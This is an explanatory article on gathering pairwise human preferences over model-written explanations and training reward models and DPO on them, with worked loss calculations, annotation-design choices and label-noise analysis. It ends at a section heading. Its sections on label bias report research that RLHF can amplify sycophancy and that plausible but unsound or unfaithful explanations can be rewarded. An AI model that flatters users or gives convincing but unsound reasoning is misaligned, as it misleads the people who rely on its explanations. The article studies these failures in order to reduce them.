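# Collecting Pairwise Human Preferences over Model-Generated Explanations for Reward Models and DPO

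## What a preference between two explanations records

A language model that proposes a diagnosis, a legal conclusion or a correction to a program can usually also write an explanation of why its answer holds or what is wrong with a different one. Developers who want better explanations can show a knowledgeable annotator two explanations of the same item and ask which is better. Each choice produces a preference pair, made up of the chosen explanation and the rejected one, and developers can use a large set of pairs to train a model to write more explanations like the chosen ones. The approach comes from chatbot training, where annotators compare whole replies. Its weakness is that annotators can prefer an explanation for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right.

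In an invented item, a man sits in a boat on a small pond with a heavy stone at his feet. He drops the stone overboard and it sinks. The question is whether the pond's water level rises, falls or stays the same. The reference answer, which people hold to be correct independently of the model, is "fall". A language model also answered "fall" and wrote two explanations, and a physics teacher must click on the better one.

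> **Explanation A.** In the boat, the stone displaces its own weight of water, but on the bottom it displaces only its own volume. Stone is denser than water, so the second amount is smaller, and the level falls.
>
> **Explanation B.** With the stone on board, the boat rides low and pushes a lot of water aside. Once the stone is dropped overboard, the boat rises and pushes aside much less. The stone now rests on the bottom of the pond, which carries its weight, so it no longer displaces any water. Total displacement has gone down, so the level must fall.

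B contains a false step, because a stone on the bottom still displaces its own volume. B reaches the right conclusion only because the error happens to favor it. If the stone were replaced by a waterlogged block exactly as dense as water, B's reasoning would still predict a fall, but the level would not change. Even so, B is fuller and easier to picture, and a teacher with forty pairs to judge might well choose it.

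How the teacher's click is used depends on the training method. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe the two main methods in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores texts, until chosen texts tend to score above rejected ones. The language model then writes new texts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards high-scoring texts, with a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs to adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the odds of each chosen text over its rejected partner, relative to those odds under the starting model. In their standard form, neither method uses any information about why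 the teacher chose one text over the other. If the teacher chose B, both methods train on its false step as part of the better text.

### Soundness, plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is sound if its steps are true and support its conclusion. A is sound and B is not. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) split roughly this idea into two criteria. A step should agree with the facts in the question, and it should follow without error from the steps before it. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to check soundness mechanically where they can, by verifying the arithmetic or running a proof checker. Where no such check exists, they accept scoring against a rubric (a list of criteria) but treat the result as weaker evidence. The teacher's click reflects soundness only to the extent that the teacher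 works through the physics.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and here B may beat A. Length, fluency and a confident tone are surface cues, features that can sway a choice without bearing on soundness. Convincing text with a flaw in its reasoning is not rare. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five leading models and found that many of the proofs in mathematical analysis were well structured but had a few subtle, fatal gaps. Average scores in that field were often near 0.88, while the share of proofs that reached the pass mark of 0.9 was lower.

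Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what led the model to its output. The boat puzzle is old, so a model might answer "fall" only because the puzzle and its solution appeared many times in its training text. In that case, even A would be unfaithful, although its physics is correct.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness in a way that later work mostly follows. They argued that a reader's approval cannot establish faithfulness because people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's workings. Anyone who understood those workings would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can supply correct labels to train or test against. A reader's judgement therefore measures plausibility. They also argued against judging explanations by an answer key, since an explanation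 of a wrong output should be as faithful as one of a right output, and comparison with the right answer shifts attention to what the model should have done.

Readers can sometimes tell that an explanation is unfaithful, for instance when its steps lead to "rise" and the model answers "fall". But this only catches explanations that are visibly inconsistent, and those tend to lose the comparison anyway. When an explanation is consistent, the teacher seems to have no way to judge whether it is faithful, because they see only two paragraphs of text and cannot see inside the model. Tests that alter a model's input or its written steps and observe the output can provide evidence of faithfulness without the teacher's opinion.

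Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because the person reading an explanation wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded of it. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the distinction to language models that explain their own answers. They count RLHF among the reasons such explanations are so convincing, and suggest that the push for plausibility may reduce faithfulness. They argue for this without measuring it. The term "faithfulness" can also mislead because, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out, many papers use it for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is much closer to soundness.

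An annotator's choice may also not reflect a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of response. Annotators may have no view and answer only because they have to. They may form a view on the spot from whatever stands out, so that a different wording or order would have led to a different answer. Or they may interpret the question differently, as when "helpful" means informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. "Better explanation" can be ambiguous in the same way, and repeating the question won't reveal this, because each person can consistently apply a different meaning. In two datasets of ratings, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments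 about harm depend more on values than judgments about the water level in a pond, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably do record genuine preferences. The explanations in the boat item differ clearly in quality, but only to a teacher who notices the difference.

### The choices a designer makes

The annotation form partly determines how much of the difference in soundness the label records. One well-documented form is the one used for NVIDIA's dataset of more than 40,000 compared chatbot replies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset and includes its full guidelines. The dataset covers general replies, not explanations specifically, but the same decisions arise.

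A designer can ask annotators one overall question or several. NVIDIA's annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and then chose between the two. The guidelines rank the criteria, with correctness above clarity and length near the bottom. Separate ratings would let the physics teacher mark B as clearer and A as more correct, a distinction lost in a single choice. But people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts rated and compared the same paintings, and comparison reduced these differences, most of all on subjective qualities. However, a comparison only ranks one text above another, and doesn't show whether either is good.

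A forced choice makes the teacher pick even when both explanations are bad or equally good. NVIDIA's form has a "neither response is valid" option but no tie, and annotators who consider two replies equal are told to slightly prefer the shorter one. This rule is convenient, but it deliberately makes the labels depend partly on length. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offers A, B, "tie" and "both bad / cannot judge", and counts length and fluency only if the responses are otherwise equal. When the responses are explanations, the last option records the same answer from a teacher who found a false step in both and a teacher who could not follow either, although only the first knows something about their quality.

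Ties are common enough to matter. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the replies of two chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, and 21.1% where the two models are close. Dropping ties makes people look more decisive than they were. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish two kinds of indecision. An annotator may see no reason to prefer either option, or may feel pulled both ways, for example when one explanation is correct but hard to follow and the other is clear but slightly wrong. A forced choice doesn't record either kind. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, though the simulated people were choosing between decision rules,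 not explanations.

Annotators can also record how strongly they prefer one explanation. NVIDIA's scale runs from "slightly better" through "better" to "much better", and the guidelines tie each step to the gap in helpfulness ratings. Even so, annotators from one of the two companies that supplied them favoured the middle strength, while answers from the other company's annotators clustered around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difference came from how the vendors trained annotators, or from easier prompts in the second group. A rating of "much better" may therefore depend as much on the annotator pool as on the text.

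The designer also decides whether both explanations defend the same answer. If A argued for "fall" and B for "rise", a teacher who knew the answer could simply pick the explanation that reached it, and the label would carry little information about the quality of the explanations. A teacher who did not know the answer might choose the more persuasive argument. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate how plausible answers to commonsense questions were, with or without a model-written argument alongside. An argument in favour raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.47 points on a five-point scale in one question set and 0.45 in the other. It lowered the rating of right answers, perhaps because arguing for an obvious answer makes people doubt it. The study collected ratings of answers rather than choices between explanations, but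 it shows that a written argument can move readers towards a wrong answer even in everyday matters.

Showing the annotator the reference answer protects against that. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, annotators see it next to the two responses. But this protects only their judgment of the answer. A teacher who knows that "fall" is correct may read B less carefully because B reaches that answer.

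Definitions of an expert vary just as much. NVIDIA required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. They could search the web but not use language models. NVIDIA also told them to skip requests for medical, legal and financial advice, so its form is little help in comparing explanations in medicine or law.

Hiding the model's name keeps reputation out of the choice, and randomising which text comes first keeps annotators who habitually click on the left from favouring one model. In NVIDIA's dataset, the average preference was -0.003 on a scale from -3 to 3, so position had little overall effect. Inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which different people give the same label, was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But the team attributes this partly to its filtering, which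 kept only the three most similar judgements for each item and removed items where even those were far apart.

Some designers also ask annotators to explain their preference, which differs from collecting preferences over explanations. In the boat item, the explanations are about the pond, while a justification such as "A is better because B gets displacement wrong" is about the two explanations. NVIDIA collected one or two sentences of justification per choice, and a keyword count found words about correctness in 49.4% of the justifications and words about length or detail in 31.2%. Just and colleagues had language models write the justifications and added them to DPO training, which in their experiments reached the same performance with as little as a third of the data. From a justification, a developer can learn what the annotator noticed, or at least what the annotator was willing to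 write down.

### When the right answer is only partly known

The boat question has an agreed answer and a short explanation that any physics teacher can check. Most items worth an expert's time lack one or both, and the reference can be incomplete in four ways.

- The final answer is known, but nobody has written a model explanation to go with it. An answer key reading "fall" cannot separate A from B. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), researchers examined science answers by many frontier models and found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of those credited as correct, depending on the model, rested on an invalid solution. Choosing explanations by their final answer would let all of these through.

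- One defect is known, but others may exist. A programmer may have a record of one bug in a piece of code, and an annotator who holds that record can reward the explanation that names it. An explanation that points to a second, real bug then looks like a mistake. NVIDIA's guidelines tell annotators to weigh the overall impact of errors instead of counting them, which is sensible advice but assumes that the annotator has found them all.

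- The recorded answer is one defensible decision among several. Two competent clinicians can read the same notes and write down different diagnoses, and whichever one entered the record becomes the reference. Some recorded answers are plainly wrong, even in physics: the expert audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six benchmarks it covered, among them incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. Training towards such a key can penalise correct reasoning.

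- The answer exists, but the annotator cannot check it in the time given. A long proof or an unfamiliar codebase may take hours to verify, and the form may allow minutes. The annotator can still compare the two texts for clarity, confidence and apparent thoroughness, and will usually have a preference. That preference is about plausibility, and in the dataset it looks the same as a choice made after an hour of checking.

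## How the choices train a reward model or a DPO model

To train on many preference pairs, developers need an assumption about how the choices arise. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each text has a hidden score and that only the gap between two scores affects how often each text wins:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

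Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of explanations A and B, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Texts with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring text wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2.20, it wins 90%. Conversely, if A wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with B, the gap $r_A-r_B$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

The formula has no term for soundness. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove that if annotators choose as the formula describes, a reward model with enough data recovers their preferences. If physics teachers tend to favour fuller explanations, fuller explanations get higher scores, whether or not their physics is correct. Dumoulin and colleagues also show that a wrong assumption about how annotators choose can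 produce a badly tuned model, and suggest that pooling annotators with diverse views carries this risk.

### From scores to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the equations for both training methods. A reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it to make this loss as small as possible:

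$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the item, $y^+$ is the chosen explanation and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, gives the score $r_\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs. The loss is small when chosen explanations score well above rejected ones.

RLHF then trains the language model to write high-scoring texts, minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

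$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, writes text $y$ for item $x$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability under the frozen starting model. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over items and over texts that the model itself writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{start}})$ over those texts and equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only accurate on texts similar to those the annotators compared.

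DPO reaches the same objective through algebra. For any score function $r$, the model that maximises the RLHF objective exactly is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can cheaply compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible text. But solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the $Z(x)$ term is the same for both explanations of an item. It cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

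$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The logarithm of each fraction is that text's log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely the text has become since training began. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the margin.

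Suppose the physics teacher chose A in the boat item, and training has already made A about 7.4 times as likely as under the starting model and B about 0.37 times as likely. The log-ratios are then +2 and −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, and the loss is −ln 0.574 = 0.554. The loss was 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were 0, so the model has moved a little towards the teacher's choice. The next update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, both with weight 0.1 × (1 − 0.574) = 0.043. This weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs with small or negative margins have the most influence. If the teacher had chosen B and the two log-ratios were swapped, the margin, loss and weight would be the same.

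Log-ratios of −3 and −6 would also give a margin of 0.3, although both explanations would then be less likely than at the start of training. This is a problem in practice. In experiments on reasoning tasks, *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports that late in DPO training the scores of rejected texts fell drastically while those of chosen texts stopped growing. The lost probability must move to other outputs, possibly to explanations that no annotator has seen. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen text, and found that its gains on mathematics word problems depended on this term.

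### Random and directional label error

*PORT* (2026) cites studies that put the rate of wrong labels in widely used preference datasets at 20% to 40%. The harm from these errors depends on whether they favour a particular kind of text. Two invented examples show the difference.

In the first example, careful annotators would prefer explanation A over B 90% of the time, but a fault in the annotation software flips 20% of the labels at random. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. The score gap that a reward model learns falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Experiments show a similar gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 0.804 on a standard test with a quarter of the training labels randomised, 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters. With all labels randomised,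 the score was 0.532, close to chance.

In the second example, annotators' errors favor the unsound explanation. Each pair contains a sound explanation and an unsound one that is fuller and more fluent, like A and B in the boat item. An annotator spots the flaw with probability $d$ and then picks the sound explanation. An annotator who misses the flaw picks the unsound one 70% of the time because of these surface cues. The sound explanation therefore wins with probability $d + 0.3(1-d)$.

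| Chance of spotting the flaw ($d$) | Sound explanation wins | Learned score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | −0.24 |
| 0.4 | 58% | +0.32 |
| 0.8 | 86% | +1.82 |

Below $d = 0.286$, the unsound explanation wins most comparisons and training rewards the flaw. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 44% more precise. Majority voting makes the labels worse, because with nine independent annotators per pair, the sound explanation would win the majority in only 36% of pairs at $d = 0.2$. The same voting would improve the randomly flipped labels, raising A's share from 74% to 94%. A developer who sees only the labels cannot tell whether the 44% comes from missed flaws or from a close contest between two good explanations. Raising $d$ requires other changes, such as more time, more expertise or a reference answer to check against.

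Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that errors average out as labels accumulate if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even if the annotators work independently. They suspect that stress during annotation causes such shifts, and propose tests for this but have not run them. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, errors that depend only on a text's position are equivalent to random flips, so a habit of clicking on the left-hand text does less harm than errors tied to content.

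Optimisation can turn a small bias into a large one. At $d = 0.2$, the unsound explanation has a score advantage of 0.24. The formula for the ideal model divides the score by $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the advantage multiplies the odds of the unsound explanation by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. A model that was equally likely to write either explanation would then write the unsound one 92% of the time, although annotators preferred it in only 56% of comparisons.

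*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Its theorem covers any measurable behaviour, including false steps in explanations. Training increases a behaviour exactly when texts that show it have a higher average exponentiated score, $e^{r/\beta}$, than texts that don't. Because the exponential gives great weight to very high scores, a few very convincing unsound explanations could be enough, even if unsound explanations score lower on average. The size of the effect also depends on the starting model, since training has little to amplify if the model almost never makes a particular mistake. In the paper's experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and they caused drift in every configuration tested.

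### Building pairs from a known final answer

Often only the reference's final answer is known. It can still influence training by determining which explanations go into a pair and which one is marked as chosen.

Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, did this with four sets of multiple-choice questions in algebra, science and logic. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to pick the right options. The trained model then wrote four explanations per question, each ending in an answer. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rather than a person, scored the explanations on logical coherence, clarity, relevance, depth of argument and factual accuracy. How they paired the explanations depended on how many of the four answers were correct.

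| The model's four answers | Chosen explanation | Rejected explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | The highest-scoring one | A lower-scoring one |
| Some correct | The highest-scoring one with a correct answer | A lower-scoring one with a wrong answer |
| None correct | A new argument, which the original model writes after being told the answer | Any of the four |

When all four answers are correct, the label depends entirely on the judging model's preferences. When none is correct, the answer key determines the label, but the chosen text was written to justify a conclusion supplied in advance. Such an argument can easily be plausible without being sound, and it may not resemble how the model would reach the answer unaided. Villa-Arenas and colleagues say that they assess how well explanations communicate, not whether they are faithful.

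A larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared the explanations with the original model's on the same five criteria. Fine-tuning on right options alone had raised accuracy but made the explanations worse, with a win rate 15.6 to 30.9 percentage points below their loss rate. After DPO with the three rules, the win rate minus the loss rate ranged from -7.0 to +6.9 points. With pairs built from the judging model's scores alone, it ranged from -13.9 to -3.2 points, so using the answer key helped. But because one Llama model scored the training explanations and another graded the results, the improvement may partly reflect a scoring bias common to Llama models. The study doesn't test whether a knowledgeable person would agree with the grades.

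Other designs add information when an answer key can't determine which explanation is better. For a model that judges generated images, *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) has a language model rank the reasoning when both answers are correct, and people then check the ranking. *CoME* (2026) rejects reasoning that reaches a correct answer through invalid steps. When every attempt fails, it uses a recorded correct line of reasoning as the chosen text, so it needs a much fuller reference than an answer key.

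A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when it is easier to reach by accident. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely combined a right answer with invalid reasoning on a set of mathematics problems with many possible answers. When the task was to choose the better of two replies, where random guessing is right half the time, models frequently picked the right reply but gave flawed reasons. The boat question has three possible answers, and many diagnostic or legal questions have only two or three serious candidates, so a matching answer to these may be weak evidence of sound reasoning.

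#### When the two explanations defend different answers

Suppose a third explanation, C, argues at length that the pond's level rises, and the teacher prefers A. A and C differ in their conclusion, their physics and their length. Training on this pair could teach the model to answer "fall", to reason correctly about displacement or to write less, and the label doesn't indicate which.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested how much the correctness of the answers matters in DPO. They collected solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from one model and used them to train a second model in four ways: preferring correct over incorrect solutions, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. Before DPO, the second model scored about 71.1% on mathematics tests. All four versions scored higher, from 71.9% to 73.0%. Preferring correct over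 incorrect solutions helped most, but even preferring incorrect over correct ones helped slightly.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning. The experiment with reversed pairs doesn't quite establish this, since nobody had selected the wrong solutions for better reasoning, and the small gains might come from something that all the solutions share. Another experiment supports their view more directly. A language model rated solutions on five aspects of reasoning, and the researchers trained only on pairs whose ratings differed widely. The most consistently useful aspect was whether each step followed from the one before, and training on 5,000 selected pairs worked as well as or better than training on the full 16,500. A machine made these ratings, and only for mathematics, so training on expert choices in other fields could give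 different results.

When both explanations in a pair reach the same answer, annotators can't base their choice on the answer, but they also lose the easiest clue that something is wrong. The pairs from which a developer could learn the most about explanations are therefore probably those with the lowest $d$.

### Which words the label affects

The log-probability of an explanation is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the item and the tokens before it. DPO applies one label to the entire sum, so choosing B pushes up the log-probabilities of its true and false sentences together. DPO can learn to distinguish true sentences from false ones only across many pairs, and only if the false ones tend to appear in the rejected explanations.

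Developers can also exclude some tokens from the loss, which is called masking. The model still uses masked tokens as context, but training doesn't directly make them more or less likely. Villa-Arenas and colleagues first fine-tuned their model with the loss applied only to the text of the correct option. The model's explanations got worse, and they suspect this happened because picking options doesn't encourage a model to articulate its reasoning.

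*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains models to predict which of two chatbot replies a person from a given country would prefer. For each recorded choice, a language model writes rationales that draw on theories of personality, culture and morality. The model is given the person's choice, so its rationales are possible explanations of that choice, not evidence of what the person thought. DPO then trains on the replies and masks the rationales. The reasoning is that many rationales are equally plausible for any one choice, so training on a particular one would fit the model to an arbitrary explanation.

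On the US data, the average match with survey responses was 0.683 without rationales, 0.699 with generic rationales and 0.726 with theory-based ones, so rationales seem useful as context. But none of these versions was trained on unmasked rationales, so the comparison doesn't show whether masking helped.

The concern about arbitrary explanations applies to other fields too. Two clinicians can justify the same diagnosis in different but equally good ways, and a preference for one justification may be a matter of taste. But masking is of little use to a developer who wants better explanations, because it excludes from the loss the tokens that the annotators compared. The loss has to include the explanation, so the model is also trained on any arbitrary preferences in the labels.

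### Ties and noise-robust variants of DPO

Standard DPO cannot represent a tie, so developers usually discard close pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) required annotators to choose between two chatbot replies, but about 22% of the items still averaged out to no preference because annotators disagreed. The team dropped these items and those with widely scattered judgements. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.489 in the raw labels and 0.878 after filtering.

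Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested the effect of keeping close pairs in the training data. In translation and summarisation, adding these pairs to standard DPO lowered performance and kept the model closer to its starting point. They then replaced Bradley-Terry with two older models that allow ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge only notices a difference above some threshold $\alpha$, so a text wins with probability $\sigma(\text{margin}-\alpha)$, which leaves some probability for a tie. With $\alpha = 1.10$, two equally good texts tie half the time. Training on a decisive label pushes the margin up, while training on a tie pushes it towards zero. The Davidson model has much the same effect with a different formula. Both versions could train on ties without the loss in performance.

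A margin of zero keeps the relative odds of the two texts the same as in the starting model, which is reasonable when both explanations are good. But if the teacher finds a false step in both, a tie doesn't make either less likely, because the loss only compares them with each other. A "both bad" label needs separate treatment, such as having an expert write a new explanation to use as the chosen one.

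The loss can also use annotators' strength ratings. Wang and colleagues compared three reward models trained from scratch. The model that ignored strength scored 91.5 on a standard test, as did the one that required a wider reward gap for stronger preferences. The third, which multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, scored 92.7. This method gives the most weight to pairs that annotators felt sure about, which helps only if they are sure for good reasons.

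Several variants of DPO try to correct for wrong labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped. Let $L$ be the DPO loss for the recorded label and $L'$ the loss for the opposite label. Conservative DPO, an earlier method, mixes the two, and their own method, robust DPO, subtracts one from the other:

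$$L_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L' \qquad\qquad L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the worked step above, $L$ is 0.554 and $L'$ is 0.854. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the conservative loss is 0.614 and the robust loss is 0.454. The conservative version stops widening the margin once the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 80%, which prevents overconfidence but leaves the learned gap too small. The robust version equals the loss on clean labels on average, so with enough data it would recover the original gap of 2.20 from the randomly flipped labels. But the bound on its error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 1.67 at a 20% flip rate, so a developer would need about 2.8 times as many pairs to keep the bound the same.

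The correction backfires when errors are directional. At $d = 0.2$, the sound explanation wins 44% of comparisons. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would treat this as a true rate of 40% moved towards 50% by random errors, and would favour the unsound explanation more strongly than standard DPO does. No choice of $\varepsilon$ below 50% would reverse the preference, because the method assumes that the majority is right.

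Other variants estimate which labels are unreliable. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) adds a parameter that changes how much each pair counts. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair, and describes an earlier method that looks for flipped labels by comparing how predictable the two texts are to a language model. *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates flipped pairs from those that carry no real preference. Such methods might detect careless clicks, but they seem less likely to detect an error that most annotators make for the same reason, since those labels agree with each other and look reliable. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls learning from errors that depend on the item an open problem for reward models.

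Even when the errors are random, the gains from a robust variant of DPO depend on the amount of noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested its variant on a task in which models write scoring rules for prioritising health workers' calls. At low noise, standard DPO averaged a reward of 729, while three settings of the variant scored between 656 and 713. At high noise, standard DPO dropped to 400, below the variant's 447 to 500.

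### Trained models often misrank their own training pairs

After DPO, a model is often no more likely to write the chosen explanation than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen text the higher probability. Most publicly available models trained with RLHF or DPO scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The team also trained its own models and tested them on the pairs used for training. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss on held-out data, DPO had corrected the ranking of fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly.

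This happens because the DPO loss rewards change relative to the starting model. In the worked step, training moved the odds between A and B by 3 log units in A's favour. If the starting model had favoured B by 10 log units, it would still favour B by 7, despite the positive margin and the falling loss. Chen and colleagues prove that if the starting model favours the rejected text by $c$ log units, the ranking is correct only once the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that threshold is 0.313, well below the 0.554 in the worked step. A gap of 10 is not extreme for whole paragraphs, because small differences add up over dozens of tokens. The pairs that were hardest to correct tended to be long, so rankings of detailed explanations may also be hard to correct.

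DPO can also go wrong when some pairs are compared much more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three responses and a model with one adjustable parameter. When one pair appeared ten times as often as the others, DPO made the best response the least likely. When all pairs appeared equally often, the best response was the most likely. Real models have far more adjustable parameters, but a dataset with many easy comparisons and few difficult ones could plausibly cause a similar problem.

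DPO can improve what a model writes even when ranking accuracy is low, because it shifts the odds between texts even if a rejected explanation remains more likely than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They also tracked win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's new texts to another model's. Early in training, the two measures rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still falling. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the model's explanations are getting better, so a developer has to have someone read new ones.

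## Crowdworkers compare GPT-3's explanations with human ones

In an early study of how people judge a model's explanations, *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to choose between explanations written by people and explanations generated by the summer 2021 version of GPT-3. They documented almost everything about the study, including the annotators' screens, exams and pay. That version of GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and its scores are now out of date, but anyone who collects such preferences today faces the same design decisions.

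The items came from two tasks. CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions with five possible answers each. In natural language inference (NLI), a reader decides whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false, or does neither. For instance, if a man is about to cook meat in a kitchen, it counts as true that a man is cooking something to eat.

Crowdworkers had already written explanations for both tasks, in the datasets CoS-E and ECQA (for CommonsenseQA) and e-SNLI (for NLI). These explanations vary a lot in quality. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The answer is "meow", and the CoS-E explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". ECQA explanations are fuller and include reasons why the other four answers are wrong.

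The researchers prompted GPT-3 for each explanation with 8 to 24 worked examples, followed by a new question and its answer. For each dataset, three crowdworkers judged each of 250 pairs, made up of a GPT-3 explanation and a human one. They could choose either explanation, "both equally good" or "both equally bad", and could tick a box if the choice was close. The published results merge the two kinds of tie.

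Crowdworkers first had to pass a paid exam on judging explanations, which the researchers graded against their own answers. The first 17 candidates scored between 5 and 14 out of 18, and the researchers set the pass mark at the median score of 11, so a qualified annotator could disagree with them on more than a third of the questions. The NLI task required a second exam, with a pass mark of 7 out of 8. In the first round, annotators typically spent about 30 seconds on a comparison.

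### Every explanation defends the reference answer

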